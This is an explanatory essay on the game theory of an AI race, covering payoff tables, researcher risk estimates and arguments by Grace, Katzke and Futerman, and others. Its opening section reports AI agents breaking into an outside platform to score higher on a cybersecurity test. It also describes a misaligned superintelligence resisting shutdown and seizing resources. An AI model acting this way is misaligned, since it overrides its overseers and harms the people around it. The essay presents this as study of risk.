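# Racing to Build Transformative AI When Winning Could Be Catastrophic

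## What an AI race is and when its payoffs reward speed

An AI race is a competition to be the first to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies are racing one another, and many people in the United States believe their country is also racing China. But the winner might cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself. Whether it makes sense to hurry therefore depends on how large the danger is, how much winning is worth, and what the rival does.

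Transformative AI goes by several names. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Superintelligence, the strongest form of transformative AI, would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The finish line is the point when a developer first builds or deploys such a system. Racing means giving up some safety or deliberation to reach it before a rival, for example by cutting safety tests short, so merely buying faster chips doesn't count. A catastrophe is an outcome ruinous for all parties, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of control over AI.

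The main corporate contenders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and some of their leaders speak openly of a race. Abraham and colleagues recount that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win. Competition between states is more one-sided. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a commission that in 2024 urged the US government to start a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Yet they judge that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do have that aim. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence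 with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

The danger to everyone comes mainly from loss of control. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding results that look right, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The reward is only a stand-in for what the engineers want, so a system can find ways of collecting it that nobody intended. Because many different goals lead to the same good behaviour in training, the engineers also cannot be sure which goal they have instilled. In an early sign of the problem, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would be far harder to stop. It would have an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, since almost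 any goal is easier to reach while running, and it could take resources that people need without any hostility towards them. The company or country that built it would not be protected. Researchers disagree about how likely all this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but also a review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

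### One table, three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help assess whether racing is worthwhile. This requires giving each outcome a value, here 0 for a catastrophe and 1 for a safe win, in which one's own side finishes first without a catastrophe. A safe loss, in which the rival finishes first without a catastrophe, has a value v between 0 and 1. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

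Suppose two developers each either race or hold back, and a safe loss is worth 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it finishes first 80 percent of the time. The developer that finishes first has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it held back. These numbers are only illustrative. Racing against a rival that holds back leads to a safe win with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and to a safe loss with probability 0.2, so its expected value is 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Each cell in the table gives a developer's own expected value, then its rival's.

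| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own side holds back | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.56, 0.82 |
| Own side races | 0.82, 0.56 | 0.675, 0.675 |

A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other side. Racing is the best response to either choice here, since it yields 0.82 rather than 0.75 if the rival holds back, and 0.675 rather than 0.56 if the rival races. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing course alone. The only one in this table is for both to race, which gives each side 0.675, although each would get 0.75 if neither raced. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after the story of two suspects who each gain by betraying the other, but who end up worse off if both betray than if both keep silent.

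If the probability that a racing winner causes a catastrophe rises from 10 to 30 percent and nothing else changes, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival falls to 0.66, less than the 0.75 from holding back. Against a rival that races, racing still pays 0.525, compared with 0.48 for holding back. Each side therefore prefers to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a trust game or stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt that the other will stay at the post. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

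At 60 percent, the dilemma disappears because holding back is best whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.75 and racing is worth 0.42. If the rival races, the values are 0.36 and 0.30. A developer that understood its own interest would therefore need no treaty to keep it from racing. A game with this structure is sometimes called a harmony game.

With these numbers, the first switch comes at a risk of about 19 percent and the second at about 43 percent, but both thresholds depend on the value of a safe loss. If a safe loss is worth nothing, so that defeat is as bad as extinction, the switches move up to 37.5 and 60 percent, and a risk of 30 percent again produces a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is can therefore disagree about which game the race is, because one of them fears losing to the rival more.

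Abraham and colleagues derive a general condition that separates the first two games. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below ½. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of finishing first from ½ to 1 − x, a gain worth (½ − x)(A − B). The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a trust game if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, the gain is 1.8, so they face a prisoner's dilemma when c = 1 and a trust game when c = 3.

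No value of c, however high, produces the third game in this model, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whatever it does and so may as well try to win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, similarly assumes that a side that holds back leaves a racing rival to build alone. In that post, the trust game begins at a risk of only 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but restraint is best against a racing rival only when doom is certain. In the table above, restraint can be best against such a rival at 60 percent because the careful developer still finishes first one time in five, and nothing goes wrong in those cases. Roussel and colleagues make a comparable assumption and also find conditions under which both states would pause regardless of each other. The third game therefore depends on whether holding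 back still makes the world safer once the rival has decided to race. If it does not, greater danger can at most turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

### What the word "race" leaves open

People who call the situation an arms race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AGI. In Ash's view, a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a dangerous AGI amounts to firing it, and a side that held back could not retaliate. Ash concludes that the arms race is inescapable unless the probability of doom is well above one half. That argument addresses the payoffs directly, whereas the fact that developers are hurrying is much weaker evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. They would also hurry in a trust game if each expected the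 other to, and they might hurry in a harmony game if they underrated the danger. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

The game may also differ from one participant to another. There are at least three standpoints from which to ask whether racing is rational, and public debate often shifts between them.

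If a rival succeeds, a company may lose its market, investors and best researchers, so losing the race can look very bad to it even if the rival's AI is safe and serves the public well. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, which gives them reasons to move fast that have little to do with who would handle the technology best.

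A state has different stakes from a company. The American government has no obvious reason to care whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first, as long as no Chinese developer does. Unlike any company, it can also slow all its domestic developers at once, so that none of them loses ground to another. Competition between American companies therefore gives it no reason to want speed. Most formal models treat a state as a single player with one set of preferences, and Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments direct the pace of their companies. That is a strong simplification. Roussel and colleagues point out that there are also games within each state. A governing party that faces an election every four years may favour short-term decisions that run against the country's long-term interest.

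Which developer finishes first matters less to humanity as a whole, and often doesn't matter at all. As Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023, it may make little difference to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a great deal to their researchers and investors. In the notation above, someone who does not care which side wins values a safe loss at 1, so racing can only do harm. In the first table, a developer that races against a restrained rival raises its own expected value from 0.75 to 0.82 but lowers the world's chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 100 to 92 percent. Everyone else therefore has good reason to want to prevent a choice that is rational for the developer.

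Humanity does have a stake in who finishes first if one contender is more reckless than the other or likely to use its power worse. A later arrival also harms people whom the technology could have helped in the meantime, a loss the table leaves out. Both considerations can make speed attractive from humanity's standpoint, but a company or government that appeals to them has to show that they hold, not just that it would gain by winning.

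### The question since 2013

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the first formal model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. For some years, only a small circle of researchers discussed the question. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that even people who feared catastrophe tended to think about building a safer machine first and thought too little about averting the dangerous one. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

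A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became the best-known advocate for racing. He argued that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind for good, which would make any arms control agreement unstable. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued against racing from the same premise. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they wrote, a race to build it invites war and loss of control, and states that want to survive face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

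In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause AI development (The Irish Times, 2026). In July 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Governments were more reluctant. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither the United States nor China was ready to follow. Commentators disagreed about which game the two countries were playing. Axios used the words "prisoner's dilemma" in a July headline, while Wagman (2026) wrote in September, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint is rational only if each side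 is confident enough that the other is constrained too, as in a trust game.

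## The argument that a dangerous finish line makes racing unwise

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, has argued since 2022 that racing to build AI can be a mistake even for a company or country that cares only about itself. This claim is stronger than the obvious objection that a race could be bad for the rest of the world. Her argument has four premises.

1. The first transformative AI has a real chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone, its builder included.
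2. Going faster raises that chance.
3. A safe loss is much better than a catastrophe.
4. A rival's speed depends partly on one's own.

Someone who accepts the first three claims must see racing as giving up some chance of survival for a better chance of victory, even though survival is worth more. If the last claim is also true, racing improves the chance of victory by less, because the rival speeds up in response.

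In a classic arms race, one side can get ahead and win. With AI, Grace wrote in TIME, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". The essay compares humanity to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob would, even though the ice may still break.

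In a more recent analogy, Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each trying to get one in before its enemies do, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A citizen can't learn what is inside by watching the neighbours haul theirs in. The distinction matters because developers cite the race to justify endangering other people and to dismiss attempts at coordination, and both justifications hold only if hurrying is in the developers' interest.

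Grace made the same point earlier with three small games. In the "arms race", weapons cost one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better choice. In the "suicide race", both players lose ten units if either builds, so nobody should build. In the "safety-or-suicide race", each of these results has a 50 percent chance. If the rival abstains, a player gets −1 on average by building and 0 by abstaining; if the rival builds, the player gets −6 on average by building and −10 by abstaining. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, as in a trust game.

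With these invented numbers, extinction is no worse than defeat, since each is a loss of ten units. Building is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, until the risk of extinction reaches 45 percent. If extinction is instead a loss of a hundred units, that threshold falls to about 8 percent.

### How likely a catastrophe is

The largest survey of AI researchers gives some idea of whether the risk is near such thresholds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but the 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published in leading AI venues, answered two years earlier, before today's AI systems existed. They divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for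 extremely bad was 5 percent, and 38 percent of the researchers gave it at least 10 percent.

Each researcher also answered one of three questions about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent for the most general wording, well above the median of 5 percent because some researchers gave very high figures.

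AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey cites the similar answers across four wordings as a sign that the finding is robust. It is robust in that the median is repeatedly at least 5 percent. But researchers asked about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI gave a higher median than those asked about one caused by AI advances of any kind, even though the first is a special case of the second. Many respondents were therefore probably giving rough impressions. Scientific American's critical article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human existence, and reports the complaint that such speculation distracts from present harms such as discrimination. That complaint is more about which harms deserve attention than about how likely a catastrophe is. Bias in who chose to respond would matter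 more to the estimates, but Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

Forecasters tend to give lower figures than AI researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a more recent figure from the prediction platform Metaculus.

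| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the forecasting study | 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction through AI by 2100 | About 3% |

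The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. Permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe in the race even if nobody dies, but only the survey of researchers includes it. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent for the risk of racing to superintelligence. They base this number on several surveys but don't calculate it from the results, so it is better seen as a judgement.

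Individual experts' estimates of the risk range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that this helps explain the disagreement. Those experts may underestimate a danger they have not studied, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its dangers, so greater familiarity does not prove the higher estimates right.

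Grace has also given some of the best reasons to think the risk is small. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace doubts that useful AI systems need to pursue goals relentlessly, since employers generally want workers who stick to their role. Grace also suggests that the systems' goals might turn out well enough, because systems that learn from many examples are good at picking up subtle things that nobody could write down. Image generators, for example, reliably give faces noses. Rendall and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that a system may recognise what its designers really want and still pursue the objective they gave it.

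The objection that the risk is small therefore has some force, but relying on it to justify racing requires a lot of confidence. In Grace's game, when extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units, racing alone is worthwhile at a risk of 5 percent but not at 10 percent, and no survey is precise enough to distinguish between those two levels of risk.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, avoid the dispute about probabilities by asking what supporters of an American race to superintelligence must already believe. Supporters must think superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It also requires a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate is not helpless. Supporters must also think that states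 recognize this advantage and put their own survival first, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to race.

If all this is true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps by sabotaging data centres or chip factories. A rival that has not noticed what is at stake might not attack, but it would not be racing either. The racing state might try to keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win, but a race that close leaves no time to spare for safety.

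The same beliefs imply that loss of control would be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control would also be more likely, because only very rapid improvement would produce such an advantage, and methods for controlling one generation of AI might fail on the next. Even if the system stayed under control, its owners could dominate their fellow citizens as well as foreign armies, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

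Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither tries to build superintelligence and 1 if both try. If only one tries, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. They therefore think an agreement could survive quite imperfect verification.

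Anyone who holds both beliefs has to take the argument seriously, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants AI for economic growth or a modest military edge. The payoffs also assume that the dangers are large. If a state that built superintelligence alone could expect a payoff of more than 10, the same table would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they later call its probability high. Their reasoning shows only that the sudden leap would make it more likely.

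Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. They are less convinced that a rival would attack, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over seemingly harmless research. But they describe other ways a war could start. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A weaker state that is losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Earlier arms races carried similar dangers, but a weapon that could take control from all sides would be new.

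### What haste changes

Racing sacrifices precautions for speed, so it raises the risk unless those precautions were useless. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and money for making AI pursue the right goals, and to make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that work.

AI researchers disagree, however, about whether slower is better. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace and 39 percent a faster one. This counts against simply equating speed with danger, but the question also covered AI's benefits, and respondents had to assume that every project changed speed equally. The results don't show what researchers think of one developer cutting its safety tests to overtake another. Grace accepts that faster progress could sometimes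 be safer, for example if speeding up made it smoother.

Finishing first is worthless if nobody will learn to control superintelligence in time. Grace points out that a more safety-minded team gains nothing by winning if it has no way to make its system safe. A fatalist might say that speed does not matter because control will come too late anyway, but that is not a reason to race.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the danger is a reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead can later use part of it to work on safety. This is one of the better arguments for speed, because it accepts that the final stage needs extra time. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China does not attack while the United States pulls ahead, and if the United States slows down once it has won the lead. They see little sign that the Trump administration would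 slow down, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about keeping AI under control.

### Whether losing is as bad as dying

Some people would rather risk extinction than accept defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

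Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could reach that position. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. A state that cares only about its own survival may treat Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad. It will then build, because a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome is better than 20 percent.

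The choice changes if defeat is bad but not fatal. Suppose that China would run the same 10 percent risk of losing control, that living under a controlled Chinese superintelligence would be a quarter as bad for the United States as extinction, and that a world without superintelligence would do it no harm. Holding back then has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.065, compared with 0.1 for building.

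Treating defeat as equal to extinction is more plausible for a state than for its people, since a conquered state may cease to exist while most of its citizens live on. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. Grace adds that a foreign victor with a safe superintelligence might build a future much like the one we would have chosen. Grace's friends answered that the victor might instead lock in foolish values permanently. A permanent tyranny would weaken the premise that defeat is better than extinction, but the fear of such a tyranny isn't evidence that it is likely.

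### A rival that will not slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba's roadmap and objected that an American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. If a rival's plans are fixed, holding back will not lead the rival to do the same.

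One company's roadmap is weak evidence about what the Chinese government would do, though. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They fear that Beijing could conclude from this story that it has to race, which would make the story true. If they are right, America's speed affects China's. But this is a prediction, and even if China would speed up in response to American haste, it might not slow down if America did.

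Grace doubts that restraint always needs a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If building dangerous AI were as clearly against each builder's interest, good information might be enough to prevent it. Countries have also avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement, although cloning might make them more competitive. The comparison with AI is imperfect because cloning never offered the prospect of a quick and decisive advantage over a rival.

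Racing is not necessarily the best reply, even to a rival that will never slow down. In Grace's example, the rival puts everything into speed. AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even if its AI is safe, the rival has a 5 percent chance of wasting the opportunity. The other side has an even chance of winning if it races too. If it works only on safety, it is sure to lose, but half the benefit of its work carries over to the rival.

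Working on safety is still better. It removes roughly half of the 14 percent chance of a bad outcome, a gain of seven percentage points. Letting the rival win the other half of the time gives up at most half of 5 percent, or two and a half points. This result depends on the rival using the safety research, which Grace's friends doubted it would do. But the rival would have good reason to use it, since nobody wants to lose control of their own AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

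### Whose interest racing serves

This argument concerns the interests of whoever is racing, and a company's founders can gain fame and fortune from winning that most people never will. Grace mentions that some people also find building a mind too interesting to leave alone, and that some hope AI will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. A later arrival could be a personal disaster for this last group even if it made humanity safer.

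The argument may therefore fail to persuade the people who are best placed to act on it. But founders are not its only audience. In warnings that we will lose if we slow down, "we" often means the United States or a particular group of researchers, and Grace objects to this usage. Many Americans don't seem to share the founders' hurry. In polling by the Future of Life Institute that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

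Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would slow things down considerably, but admitted having little evidence. Within six months, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to nuclear war, and their companies kept building AI. Either the signers were less convinced than they seemed, or a founder can believe in the danger and still expect to gain by going first.

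## When lowering the risk is worth more than winning

A developer that slows down lowers the risk of catastrophe but also its own chance of finishing first. A short formula shows when this is worthwhile, even for a developer that cares only about itself. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Putting a value on the race

The win probability q is the chance that one's own side finishes first, so the rival finishes first with probability 1 − q. The catastrophe risk p is the chance that the first arrival ends in catastrophe. As before, a catastrophe has a value of 0, a safe win 1 and a safe loss v. If the risk is the same whoever finishes first, the expected value of the race is

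(1 − p)(q + (1 − q)v)

The part in the second bracket is the average value of a race that ends safely, and 1 − p is the chance that it does. If the risk is a when one's own side finishes first and b when the rival does, the expected value is

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)v

which reduces to the simpler formula when a and b both equal p.

The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. Any other two numbers would lead to the same decisions, as long as the safe win had the higher one. But choosing v requires a real judgement. To find it, imagine a developer that is certain to lose safely unless it takes a gamble that would lead to either a safe win or a catastrophe. The largest risk of catastrophe it would accept is 1 − v, the winner's advantage. A developer with v = 0.9 would accept a 10 percent risk. One with v = 0.5 would accept a 50 percent risk,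 which someone who casually says that losing would be half as good as winning may not intend.

Defeat can be unpleasant even when v is high. Roussel and colleagues use a scale on which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. In the common notation, the winner's advantage is W/(1 + C). If the loser gets nothing (W = 1) but a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good (C = 9), v is still 0.9. A person who dreads defeat can therefore still have good reason to avoid almost any extra risk, if they dread catastrophe much more.

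### How much risk racing can justify

Suppose a safe loss is worth half as much to the developer as a safe win (v = 0.5), and slow development gives even odds of winning and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Slow development is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675. Racing raises the chance of winning to 70 percent, so a safe ending is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average. If p is the risk of catastrophe from racing, racing is better only when (1 − p) × 0.85 is more than 0.675, so p must be below about 20.6 percent. The developer would therefore still gain slightly from racing if it doubled everyone's risk to 20 percent.

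The same 20-point gain in win probability justifies very different risks at other values of v.

| Value of a safe loss (v) | Value of slow development at 10% risk | Racing pays only while its risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 35.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 20.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 11.9% |

The developer can accept almost 26 extra percentage points of risk if defeat is as bad as extinction, but fewer than two if defeat is nearly as good as victory. In general, racing is worthwhile if it raises the average value of a safe outcome by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of one.

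The model by Roussel and colleagues allows a similar calculation for two states that each either race or pause. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while one that pauses and wins never does. When the states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about the technology, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Converted to the common notation, the model's formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if v is above about 0.61. Against a racing rival, it should pause only if v is above about 0.90, because pausing then cuts its chance of winning to 18 percent and leaves most of the danger in place. Between those values, a state does best by matching its rival's choice. Both thresholds can be calculated this precisely only because the model's inputs are given exact values.

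### The exchange rate between risk and winning

Instead of comparing two complete plans, a developer can ask how much win probability it should give up for a slightly lower risk. An extra point of win probability turns a safe loss into a safe win one time in a hundred, and only if no catastrophe happens, so it adds (1 − p)(1 − v) points of value. A point less risk saves the average value of a safe ending, which is q + (1 − q)v points. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the exchange rate. A point less risk is worth

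(q + (1 − q)v) / ((1 − p)(1 − v))

points of win probability. With even odds and a 10 percent risk, this is about 0.56 if v = 0, 1.67 if v = 0.5 and 10.6 if v = 0.9. The two are worth the same at v ≈ 0.29. Above that value, a developer choosing between a point of safety and a point of win probability should take the safety.

The rate applies only to small changes, because it shifts as the developer becomes likelier to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. At v = 0.5, a rate of 1.67 would make 20 points of win probability worth 12 points of risk, but the break-even calculation above allowed only 10.6.

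For the same reason, lowering the risk is worth more to a leader than to a laggard. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and losing the race is worth nothing. A developer with a 90 percent chance of winning should accept at most one extra percentage point of risk to gain one percentage point of win probability, while a developer with a 10 percent chance should accept up to nine. Roussel and colleagues find that a front-runner may therefore pause while the laggard keeps racing, which they call "subversion".

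The rate also rises with the risk. With even odds of winning and v = 0.5, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 1.67 points of win probability when the risk is 10 percent, and 3 points when it is 50 percent. Winning is worth less to someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely than to an optimist, because they expect a win to end in catastrophe more often. This counts against the common fatalistic view that if a catastrophe is likely, one may as well try to win.

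*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates a related quantity, how much safety must improve for a company to accept each month of delay. In its model, three AI companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chances. Under Gan's figures, losing without a catastrophe is worth a quarter as much as winning without one, so v = 0.25.

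When all three companies are level, a month's delay lowers a company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. The payoff also comes later, which reduces its value by another 0.25 percent. To make up for both losses, the delay must raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by roughly 2.75 percent of its current level. But each company creates only a third of the shared danger, so delaying alone reduces that danger by only a third as much as a joint delay would. A company will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 8.3 percent of its current level. If a rule slowed all three together, none would fall behind, and an improvement of 0.25 percent would be enough.

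The gap is large, but neither figure comes from measuring how companies behave. Gan assumes that racing companies run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a number from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and then sets the importance of speed so that they choose to spend half their computing power on research. When the assumed risk is 25 percent, the reduction in risk needed to justify a month's delay falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. That is still about seven times the reduction needed under a common rule. A company may thus have good reason to support a rule that makes everyone wait, even if it would be foolish to wait alone.

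### When a rival's victory seems worse than catastrophe

Some advocates of racing seem to put v at or below zero. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk". We can't infer the essay writer's v from this phrase, because a risk can be the greatest by being the most likely. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly stay under control could call a Chinese victory the greatest risk without thinking it worse than extinction.

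For anyone who does think it worse, v is negative, and racing can be the better choice even at enormous risk. At v = −0.5, slow development in the earlier example is worth only 0.225, so racing is better if its risk is below about 59 percent. At v = −1, slow development is worth nothing, so racing is better at any risk short of certainty.

Below that point, a race with even odds has a negative average value even if it ends safely, so the developer would prefer a certain catastrophe to its chances in the race. The general threshold is v = −q/(1 − q). For a developer with only a 20 percent chance of winning, it is v = −0.25. Anyone who says defeat is far worse than extinction, but would not choose extinction over a fair chance of victory, has overstated how bad they think defeat is.

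Someone can still sincerely hold a negative v, for instance if they expect losing to lead to a permanent and cruel tyranny. But v has to be an average over everything the rival might do after winning, weighted by likelihood, not just the worst case.

### The selfish case for a safer rival

A developer that loses the race would much rather the rival's AI be safe, provided that a safe loss is better than a catastrophe. In the general formula, each one-point drop in the rival's risk b raises the developer's expected value by (1 − q)v points, which is positive whenever v is above zero and the rival has any chance of winning. With even odds and v = 0.5, the gain is a quarter of a point.

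A developer that is behind may gain more from its rival's safety than from its own, because its own precautions protect it only if it wins, and it will probably lose. Lowering its own risk a by one point is worth q points, and lowering the rival's risk by one point is worth (1 − q)v points, so the rival's safety matters more if (1 − q)v is larger than q. At v = 0.9, this is true for any developer with less than about a 47 percent chance of winning.

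A developer therefore has a selfish reason to give away safety research. Suppose that both sides run a 10 percent risk, each is equally likely to win, and v = 0.5. If sharing a method halves the rival's risk, the developer's expected value rises from 0.675 to 0.6875. Sharing might also help the rival move faster or leave the developer less time for its own work, but it is still worthwhile as long as the developer's chance of winning stays above about 47 percent. The benefit would be smaller if the rival responded to its lower risk by hurrying.

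At v = 0, the developer has no stake in how safe its rival's AI is. If v is negative, it would want that AI to fail, even though the failure would kill its own people too.

Grace built this kind of spillover into a spreadsheet that anyone can copy and change. In it, Alice and Bob each divide their effort between safety and speed. Alice's chance of winning rises along an S-shaped curve as she invests more in speed relative to Bob. Each side's AI gets the full benefit of that side's safety work and a fraction of the benefit of the other side's. Winning then leads to one of several futures, from utopia to the permanent adoption of bad values. In a second version, both sides choose their speed, but the amount of safety work is fixed.

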